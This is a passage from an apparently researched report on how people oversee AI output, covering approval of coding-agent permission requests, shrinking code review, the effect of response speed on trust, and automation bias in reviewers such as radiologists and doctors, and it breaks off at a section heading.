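A second survey, reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected. Many were more willing to grant permission when the agent was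 working in an isolated environment, where a mistake could do little damage. Checking selectively in this way is sensible, provided that the risky requests are easy to recognize.

Dangerous requests may not stand out enough for users to catch them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone can't show over-reliance, because most of the requests are probably harmless and approving them is correct. So Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a pattern that resembles automation complacency.

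Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise human failure. The testers were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they may have cared less about the consequences than a programmer would at work. Still, more than 900 people approved the command, which was meant to be easy to recognise as dangerous.

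Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them for a whole task, so they are much less compliant with plans than with permission requests. A plan is complete and presumably looks as polished as anything else Claude writes, so a finished appearance doesn't always discourage people from objecting. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and a bad one could waste the whole session, whereas permission requests arrive by the dozen and interrupt the work. A rejected plan doesn't always mean that the user found a mistake, though, since people may just want something different.

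Users appear to supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble and stepping in when necessary.

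The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the data less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points. It is also unclear how many interruptions involve checking. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), which suggests that they were paying attention. But 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

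We would also expect some increase in interruptions even if supervision stayed the same, because users who approve each step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while users with automatic approval must interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have been more willing to trust it from the beginning.

### When there is too much to read

Software companies keep unusually good records of checking, because programmers normally review each other's work. A programmer submits a proposed change, known as a pull request, and a colleague can comment on it before approving it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average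 developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI had written about 90% of them. (Not all of the increase was necessarily due to AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46%.)

Human review did not keep up. The share of changes reviewed by at least one other person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. People approved about half of all changes without comment, both before and after. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

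Reviewers did more work overall, even though the share of changes with comments fell from 39% to 21%. The company was producing 3.1 times as many changes, so the number with comments rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

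There is little sign that reviewers approved AI code because it looked finished. He et al. compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, the AI-written changes were no less likely to receive a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. The comparison is imperfect because the company decided which changes to label as AI-written, but it suggests that reviewers were overloaded rather than swayed by how finished the code looked.

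*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides similar evidence. In a set of code changes where AI use was much less common, reviewers' comments per thousand lines have roughly halved since early 2024. The decline occurred even in changes with no detectable AI involvement. Some of those changes may have involved undetected AI use, but if a polished appearance were the main cause of the decline, code written by people should have been largely unaffected.

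Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. This is the best evidence here that people can check less without visible harm. Much of the earlier review may have added little, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught.

The reversal rate is still a weak test of quality. A stable share of a larger total means more reversals, and the number per developer rose by about 40%. Developers also submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes, while their total output rose 1.8 times, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem with it, so code that is merely confusing or hard to maintain may stay in place for years,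 and a defect can take longer to surface if nobody has read the code closely.

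## Does the speed of the answer change how people work with it?

The housing charity manager's report arrived complete in ten seconds, and most studies of instant drafts can't separate the effect of speed from that of completeness. The few researchers who have come close to varying only the wait found little evidence that people accept an answer more readily because it arrived quickly.

Speed also has several parts. The time to first token is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of the answer (a token is a word or part of one). Most assistants then stream the rest, showing the text as the model writes it. At 25 tokens a second, a 400-word report takes about 20 seconds to appear, so a user who sees the first word after two seconds waits more than 20 for the last. A service can also store an answer and show all of it at once when somebody repeats the question.

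### What a wait might do

Three accounts of waiting lead to different predictions:

| Account | What people should think of a faster answer | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is a sign of competence | It is better | Check less |
| Delay is a sign of deliberation | It is worse | Check more |
| Waiting is a cost | No particular change | Make more requests, because each costs less |

The first two predictions about checking also assume that people check an answer less when they think it is good, which may not be true.

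Some of the best evidence for the competence account predates ChatGPT. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) ran seven studies in which people judged forecasts, such as how a student would do at university or who would win a football match. People generally rated an algorithm's forecasts as less accurate if it had supposedly taken longer to make them. In one study, 200 people each chose three of an algorithm's football predictions and earned a small bonus for any that came true. Of their choices, 63.5% were predictions labelled as taking about one to three seconds rather than about 11 to 13.

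Efendić and colleagues found that people preferred slow predictions from human forecasters. Most people considered forecasting hard for a person but easy for an algorithm, so they gave an algorithm no credit for extra effort. When the researchers described a forecast as very difficult, people rated slower forecasts as more accurate, averaged across human and algorithmic forecasters. The implications for AI drafts therefore depend on whether the user thinks writing a report is hard for a machine. Participants only read about the delays, in phrases such as "after a long pause", and did not experience them.

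Under the deliberation account, a user might assume that a slow chatbot is thinking hard, much as people often judge each other's work by how long it took. In an older experiment that Efendić and colleagues describe, people thought more highly of a painting when told it had taken the artist 18 hours instead of four.

### Waiting for the first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people in the United States an assistant based on GPT-4o and randomly assigned them to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer to begin. The text then appeared at 25 tokens a second for everyone. About half the participants did creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan or filling in the missing middle of an article. The others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of becoming an artist.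 Each person completed three tasks and entered their final answers in a separate box below the chat.

Even a 20-second wait for each answer made no detectable difference to how often people prompted, copied or pasted. They sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks.

But the wait did affect what people thought of the answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after two-second waits, 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found answers more useful after nine seconds than after two (6.44 against 6.19). Ratings of trust didn't differ detectably. The differences are small but favour the deliberation account over the competence account. Of the 140 people who said they noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

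Slow answers may therefore be the ones people examine too little. Felicia Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that a designer could make a model seem more powerful than it is just by slowing it down. Her experiment didn't test whether people miss more errors when answers are slower.

The lack of a difference in behaviour is weaker evidence than it may seem. Tan and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect medium-sized effects, not small ones. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that if the two-second and 20-second groups had really differed by one prompt, out of an average of nearly six, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. The researchers also excluded 63 of 309 people because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. The allowed overrun was 0.4 seconds in the two-second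 group and four seconds in the 20-second group, so the exclusions may have affected the groups unevenly.

A larger gap is that Tan and colleagues didn't analyse edits to the final text. They counted pastes, which doesn't distinguish a person who pasted a slogan and submitted it unchanged from one who pasted it and then rewrote every word. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about draft reuse. Nobody in the study received an instant draft either, because even the fastest answers took two seconds to start and then appeared gradually.

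The interface showed only a pulsing cursor during the wait, whereas some assistants now show the model's reasoning. Seeing that reasoning can make people more likely to agree with the AI. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants' final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time when they saw no reasoning and 90.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. When participants had relevant information that the AI lacked, agreement was 77.3% with no reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Brief reasoning had nearly the same effect as extensive reasoning, so seeing any reasoning seems to have mattered more than the amount.

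### Answers that appear all at once

A French government website, compar:IA, has provided a test in which the speed of an answer varied but the text stayed the same. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models side by side and can vote for the better one. From March 2026, when a visitor repeated an earlier prompt, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer to save money. A random draw determined whether a model's answer was replayed or new. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used this draw as a natural experiment. The median new answer took 4.3 seconds and appeared gradually, while the median replay took 0.3 seconds and appeared almost at once.

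The replays won only 22% of the decisive votes (those that weren't ties) against new answers. Among answers to the same prompt, being replayed lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. If people took speed as a sign of competence, the replays should have done at least as well as the new answers.

Chen and colleagues also found 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when shown all at once. On average, the same text won 57% of those votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once. Voters were more likely to call the text superficial or incorrect when it appeared at once, and less likely to call it complete. The words were identical, so these voters can't have been catching extra errors, and a low opinion of an answer is not evidence that someone has checked it.

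The replays changed both how fast the text appeared and whether people could watch it unfold, so the experiment can't show which mattered. People may give more credit for work they can see being done, a tendency known as the labor illusion, or they may find a sudden block of text harder to follow. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) offers some support for the second explanation. It varied how AI text appeared on screen and found that this affected both reading comfort and judged quality. Some participants said that text was uncomfortable to read when it came too fast.

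Part of the penalty came from comparing answers side by side, which the charity manager wouldn't do with a single draft. Visitors could give individual answers a thumbs-up. When both answers in a pair were new, visitors gave a thumbs-up to 5.6% of them. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay beside a new answer, but only 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay.

Many of the prompts were also unlike requests for a report. Some were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers that the site could have replayed. The penalty also appeared for long answers. It was an estimated 48 points for answers over 1,500 characters and 19 points for those under 300, although the trend with length was uncertain.

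### Slower answers and fewer questions

Visitors who saw a replay thought less of the answer, but they were not detectably more or less likely to ask a second question. Chen and colleagues then tested whether waiting itself affected what people did next, using 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers were new. Some answers were unusually slow because the model's provider was busy. The researchers compared answers from the same models, adjusted for length, and used delays in other visitors' conversations to isolate the effect of this congestion.

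Slower answers did not get detectably more or fewer votes. But while an average of 23.1% of visitors asked a second question, each doubling of the wait reduced that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The drop came mostly from the slowest fifth of conversations, where waits were often around one or two minutes. Among the rest, a somewhat longer wait made little difference.

The researchers found a similar pattern in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that offered free access to ChatGPT. In about 4.4 million replies from 2023 to 2025, users were less likely to send another message after a slower reply. The median reply took six seconds, and most of the decline appeared between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest tenth. The evidence was less consistent for GPT-4 and later models, where the estimate based on congestion was slightly positive but too uncertain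 to show an effect in either direction.

On compar:IA, instant answers did badly in votes, and fast answers led to more questions than very slow ones. These results count against the simple claim that speed makes people settle for what they get. If it did, we would expect instant answers to do well and fast answers to end conversations sooner. The results fit the idea that waiting puts people off. They also fit Simon's suggestion that people become choosier when good options are easy to find, although we can't tell from the logs whether users were choosy or just curious.

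However, asking a follow-up question is not the same as revising one's own work. The user might be starting a new topic or asking the AI to do the rewriting. Someone who stops asking may have what they need, have given up, or be editing the draft in another window. The logs don't show which of these happened.

Slow answers could lead people to ask fewer follow-up questions and revise more by hand. If the assistant takes a minute to rewrite a paragraph, the manager may find it quicker to fix it herself, whereas if it takes two seconds, she may ask for five versions and never edit the text. One of Tan and colleagues' participants, who faced 20-second waits, reported putting as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid needing another. Only 12 of the 140 people who noticed a delay described changing their approach, though, so such changes may be uncommon.

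### Delays of a fraction of a second

Code completion is a useful comparison because companies can test small delays on many users. GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept or ignore each suggestion. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a randomized test by Microsoft in which a less efficient setting made suggestions take about 11% longer to appear. Programmers accepted 7.9% fewer suggestions, but they also saw 8.4% fewer, so the proportion they accepted barely changed. Presumably, some suggestions arrived too late to be shown because the programmer had already typed something else.

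Microsoft also measured how much accepted code remained after five minutes, which is closer to a measure of revision than anything in the chatbot experiments. The slower setting made no detectable difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the fall in acceptances. The slower setting also produced responses about 13% shorter, so the two settings differed in more than speed.

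In a separate test, Microsoft removed a deliberate 200-millisecond pause before showing stored suggestions. This had no detectable effect on acceptance either, although the margin of error was about plus or minus 12 percentage points.

Observational studies have linked faster suggestions to both higher and lower acceptance. Meta's engineers reported in *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) that programmers accepted a smaller share of suggestions when delays were longer. But *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions had taken longer to generate than rejected ones. Both findings could be true, because a longer suggestion takes more time to generate and may be more useful, while a late one may interrupt the programmer's typing.

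### Before the answer or after it

A pause after an answer appears gives people time to compare it with what they know. If the pause comes before the answer, they have nothing to check yet, though they can plan what to look for. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, only five people described using that wait productively, for instance by rereading the instructions.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried both kinds of pause. Participants answered 30 science questions, each with two options. They first chose an answer alone, then saw the advice of a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers used that rating to decide what would happen on the next question:

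| Trust in the AI | Position of the 10-second pause | What the participant saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Before the advice | A message that the AI was thinking | No clear improvement |
| 9 or 10 | After the advice | The advice, with a request to consider it carefully | Less over-reliance and more accurate decisions |

The two pauses were equally long, so their length can't explain the different results. Tan and colleagues also found that longer waits before an answer didn't detectably change what people did.

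But Srinivasan and Thomason changed more than the position of the pause. The early pause came when trust was low and was meant to stop people from rejecting good advice, while the late pause came when trust was high and was meant to stop them from accepting bad advice. Only the late pause came with a request to think carefully, and that request might have helped without any delay. A fairer test would use both positions at both levels of trust, with the same message. Each condition also had only about 30 people, and some contributed many more high-trust or low-trust decisions than others.

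The participants had also committed to their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they could compare the two during the pause. The manager who asks for a complete report has no answer of her own to compare. She would also need a longer pause. Ten seconds may be enough to reconsider a choice between two options, but at an ordinary speed she would read only about the first 40 words of a 400-word report in that time.

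## Why do errors in a draft get past the person reviewing it?

The housing charity manager may read all 400 words of her report before sending it and still miss the wrong total. Aviation researchers were studying a similar problem long before ChatGPT, and most discussions of AI drafts now borrow their terms "automation complacency" (watching less closely) and "automation bias" (following the output instead of looking for evidence). Both help explain why reviewers miss errors, but they come from research on people monitoring instruments, which is different from reviewing a report.

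### Watching a machine that usually works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

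The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, it stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. But when participants had only to watch the systems, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed.

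The participants had no trouble seeing the failures when they had nothing else to do. They missed them when other work competed for their attention and nothing in the routine had prompted them to look again. The experiment's main comparison was between constant and changing reliability. That comparison didn't test whether people relax as a system gets better, although the experiment is often taken to show that they do.

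Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem that the system failed to flag, and errors of commission, in which the person acts on wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent bias.

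### From instruments to drafts

Like the pilot, the manager has other tasks competing for her attention. She probably reads her draft between a phone call and a budget meeting, and if the last eight drafts were fine, checking the ninth will seem a poor use of her time. But she can reread a paragraph, while a pilot who looks away may miss the moment when something goes wrong.

In other ways, the manager's job is harder than that of someone monitoring a mostly reliable system, who waits for an occasional failure and can recognise it on sight. A reviewer has to judge every sentence, and a wrong total looks just like a right one. The manager could read the sentence closely and still miss the error, because the evidence of it is in her spreadsheet. Close reading therefore isn't enough unless the reviewer also compares the draft with something else.

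She must also notice what the draft leaves out. Every sentence can be true even if the draft never mentions that enquiries from one district went uncounted in March. Polish may make such gaps harder to spot, as Atlassian's experiment with the missing plan suggested.

The nearest evidence on omissions comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. With the prompts, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology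 news site AuntMinnie. The readers seem to have treated the missing prompt as a sign that there was nothing to see.

That study was small, and the researchers chose a set of cases with far more AI errors than normal. But the people reading the images at least had the cancer in front of them, while the manager has to think of the missing district herself.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

Missing an error isn't always a sign of carelessness or bias. Checking takes time, and sometimes the time is worth more than the errors it would prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the manager's draft contains an error, and an error would cost her 60 minutes to put right later. A five-minute check would catch 80% of errors. On average, the check saves her:

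chance of an error × share of errors caught × cost of an error = 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes

If a five-minute check would save a reviewer 4.8 minutes on average, skipping it is reasonable. If an error would lose her 120 minutes, the same check would save 9.6 minutes on average, and skipping it is a mistake.

The answer depends on numbers that she has to guess. If errors cost 120 minutes and she believes that 5% of drafts contain one, when the true figure is 10%, she will skip a check that she ought to make:

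| Error rate she assumes | Cost of an error | Saving she expects from a 5-minute check | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 60 minutes | 4.8 minutes | Skips it, reasonably |
| 10% (correct) | 120 minutes | 9.6 minutes | Checks |
| 5% (true rate 10%) | 120 minutes | 4.8 minutes | Skips it, losing 4.6 minutes on average |

Some complacency may be a reasonable inference from too little evidence. If 10% of drafts contain an error, about 35% of users would receive ten drafts in a row without one (0.9^10), and they might sensibly conclude that the assistant is better than it is. Someone who rarely checks will also hear only about the errors that trustees or colleagues happen to notice, so she could underestimate the error rate for a long time.

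The result also depends on whose time the manager counts. If a wrong total would take her ten minutes to apologise for but take up the trustees' whole afternoon, she will nearly always skip the check if she counts only her own time. She could also do a quicker check. A one-minute look at the totals that caught half of all errors would save three minutes on average in the 60-minute case, so it would be worth doing even though the full check isn't.

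The example leaves out the time the manager would need to fix the errors she finds, and an average is a poor guide when one rare mistake could close the charity. But it still shows that she can be right to skip the check as a rule, even if she sometimes sends a draft she should have rejected.

### When marking an error means more work

A large experiment tested whether people report fewer errors when reporting them takes more effort. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use it as a main example of automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They say participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when the participants viewed AI favourably. Both statements are true, but the full results are less alarming.

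Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's, and had to say whether the value was correct. Half of the participants only had to mark a value as wrong if they thought it was. The others also had to find and enter the right one, which made "correct" the quickest answer for them.

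As expected, people who had to supply the right value marked fewer suggestions as wrong and let more errors through. But they also marked fewer correct values as wrong. Overall, they judged 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% in the other group, though the groups' accuracy didn't differ detectably once Beck and colleagues adjusted for the participants' characteristics. Having to find the right value may have made some people look again and realise that the AI was right, or it may have made them more reluctant to object to anything.

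Whether that trade-off is good depends on the work. A false alarm about an emissions figure wastes a few minutes, but a missed error may end up in a published database.

Accuracy of 68% is also less impressive than it sounds. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value, so somebody who marked everything as wrong would have scored 57%. How well people did depended heavily on the type of error:

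| What was wrong with the suggested value | Share of errors that participants caught |
|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real number from the table, but for the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A number that broke the rules on which emissions count | 31% |

Participants could catch the misspelt numbers by comparing two figures. To catch the errors in the last row, they had to understand the rules printed at the bottom of every screen. One correct suggestion also required specialist knowledge of two ways to count the emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. It's hard to call that automation bias, since most people rejected the AI's suggestion. They seem not to have known enough to judge it, which is a different problem from not paying attention.

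Participants spent about the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so there is no sign that errors made them slow down. If the manager's five-minute check catches only 31% of errors instead of 80%, it saves 3.7 minutes even when an error wastes 120 minutes, so the check takes longer than it saves. She would need a more effective way to check rather than more of the same checking.

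Beck and colleagues also varied the first three suggestions, which were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. The variation made no meaningful difference to the next seven answers, although Bengio and colleagues write that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. Three tables may be too few to build or destroy trust, but the result counts against the idea that a couple of good drafts are enough to make people careless.

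Attitudes to AI were more clearly linked to performance. Among the roughly 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those more favourable to AI missed more errors and were less accurate overall, though they also raised fewer false alarms. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making people more sceptical would make them more accurate.

The participants had little reason to care about the emissions figures. Half of them could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the top 10%, which made it worth less than 8p on average. The bonus made no meaningful difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that having no stake in the task explains much of the automation bias in the research it covers. Five of the studies that found bias used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting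 whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and four more with experts found none.

### Doctors who sent faulty drafts

Primary care doctors answering patients' messages are experts doing familiar work, but a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) suggests that this doesn't protect them very well against missing errors in AI drafts. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft of the reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers examined whether the doctors edited them out before "sending" the replies.

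According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the 20 doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of them failed to deal properly with each error. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

If 35% to 45% is the range across the four drafts, then seven to nine doctors sent each one unedited. The gap between the two sets of figures means that at least four more must have changed something and left the error in. A hospital that tracked only how often its doctors edited drafts would have counted those doctors as careful.

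The study included only twenty doctors and used a simulation with no real patients. Doctors would probably do better in a clinic, because in the live pilots they discarded most drafts, and a faulty draft does harm only if a doctor decides to use it. On the other hand, they might miss more errors in the drafts they do use, because they had no other work during the simulation and the aviation research suggests that people catch fewer failures when they're busy.

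We also don't know how many mistakes the same doctors would have made without the drafts. In an experiment Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be the ordinary habit of trusting a competent-sounding source when unsure, and a doctor who signs a reply drafted by a junior colleague runs the same risk.

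### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The most striking figures on automation bias predate most use of AI drafts. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists with a simulated AI. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The AI suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of images that the radiologists rated correctly:

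| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures overstate the damage that wrong suggestions do. Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison with radiologists reading without the AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes. The correct suggestions presumably helped, so the middle column is higher than it would be for unaided readers. If an inexperienced radiologist would get 60% right alone, wrong suggestions lower that by 40 percentage points and correct ones raise it by 20. A 40-point drop would still be large, but a hospital deciding whether to use the system would need to know both numbers.

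Experience helped in this study without solving the problem, but it helped more in other studies. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked an aneurysm on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so the study could easily have missed a small effect among the very experienced.

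*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation with trainee radiologists. Wrong estimates from the language model nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on cancerous cases, while trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation were about as accurate as before. But even when the AI was right, the early-stage trainees chose the correct BI-RADS category for only 44% of the cancerous cases. They were already weak at the task, so not all of their errors came from trusting the AI.

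These studies fit the emissions trial fairly well. The less people know about a subject, the less able they are to test a suggestion against their own judgement. This suggests an AI draft is most dangerous to the person who most needs one. The manager will probably spot an odd sentence about her own tenants, but she may not know whether the draft's summary of a new housing law is right.

General training in AI may not replace knowledge of the subject. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received sound suggestions from a language model, and half received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

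### Do rarer errors matter less?

All of these experiments used far more errors than most people would tolerate from an assistant:

| Experiment | Flawed suggestions or drafts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of the 7 scored tables | 57% |
| The trial of AI-trained physicians | 3 of 6 cases | 50% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | 30% |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 draft replies | 22% |

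Sánchez objects that the error rate in the mammography study far exceeds that of systems in clinical use. This is a good objection, but the gap is smaller for written drafts than it first appears. Hu and colleagues cite an early study of replies to cancer patients in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts could have led to severe harm or death. That is a third of the rate in Biro's simulation, but it counts only the worst errors. In the same study, from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, doctors judged only 58% of the drafts good enough to send without editing.

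Neither GPT-4's record nor the experiments show how often current assistants make mistakes of this kind, but errors haven't disappeared. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study that used 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors to evaluate drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models. According to a summary by C4TBH, the drafts frequently introduced errors, often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions, and could take longer to edit than a reply would take to write. The missing questions are errors of omission. A reply about headaches can read well without asking how long they have lasted, and a doctor in a hurry may not think to add the question.

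It is plausible that rarer errors are harder to catch, but the direct evidence is thin. A doctor who finds a mistake in every fifth draft will keep looking for them, but one who finds a mistake in every hundredth will probably stop. Consistent with this, Anthropic's testers refused requests less often as they approved more of them. However, Parasuraman and colleagues' main result concerned steady reliability, not high reliability, and Beck and colleagues found that an early run of correct suggestions made no meaningful difference. A proper test would give different reviewers the same errors, spread among 10 drafts for some and 200 for others.

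Even if the reply is right, better models could still leave fewer errors in finished work. Suppose that 22% of drafts contain an error and reviewers miss 70% of them, roughly as in Biro's simulation. About 15 of every 100 drafts then go out with an error. If a better model makes errors in only 2% of drafts, and reviewers relax and miss 90% of them, fewer than two in 100 go out with an error.

People may offset some of that gain by sending more drafts. If the better model led an office to send about nine times as many, it would send as many errors as before. People may also start to use AI drafts for more serious work, where each error does more harm. The remaining errors may also differ in kind. If models stop confusing digits but still sometimes misapply a rule, the remaining errors will be more like the ones that only 31% of Beck's participants caught.

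The manager's calculation changes too. With a 2% error rate, her five-minute check saves less than two minutes on average if an error would lose her 120 minutes, so she should skip it. The check is worthwhile only if an error would be worse than losing about five hours. An error in a routine quarterly report probably wouldn't be, but one in a grant application or a patient's prescription easily could be. The reviewer would see the same fluent draft and the same run of good results in either case.

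## Does it matter whether the person or the AI starts first?

The manager of the housing charity could ask the assistant for a complete report and edit it, or write her own account of the quarter and then ask the assistant what she has missed. In studies that varied the order, people who started with the AI usually ended up closer to its ideas. Whether this makes their work worse seems to depend on how much time they have and what they could have produced alone.

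### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting point when forming or revising a judgement. In the best-known examples, people who start from a high number give higher estimates than people who start from a low one. A draft supplies many starting points, including its topics, their order and its wording. Suppose the assistant organises the charity's enquiries by month. The manager can change any sentence in seconds, but she would have to rewrite most of the report to organise it by district. She will probably keep the monthly structure, even if the trustees would learn more from a report organised by district.

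*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's verdicts alongside the image. Others recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the verdicts and could revise it. The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took about as long overall.

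They also rarely changed their diagnosis when the AI disagreed with it, so people seem to anchor on their own first answers too. This hurt their accuracy, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists in this test. But the radiologists who saw its output from the start were only marginally more accurate, since they followed its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Deciding first therefore made radiologists more independent of the AI but did not improve their diagnoses.

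### Ten minutes or thirty

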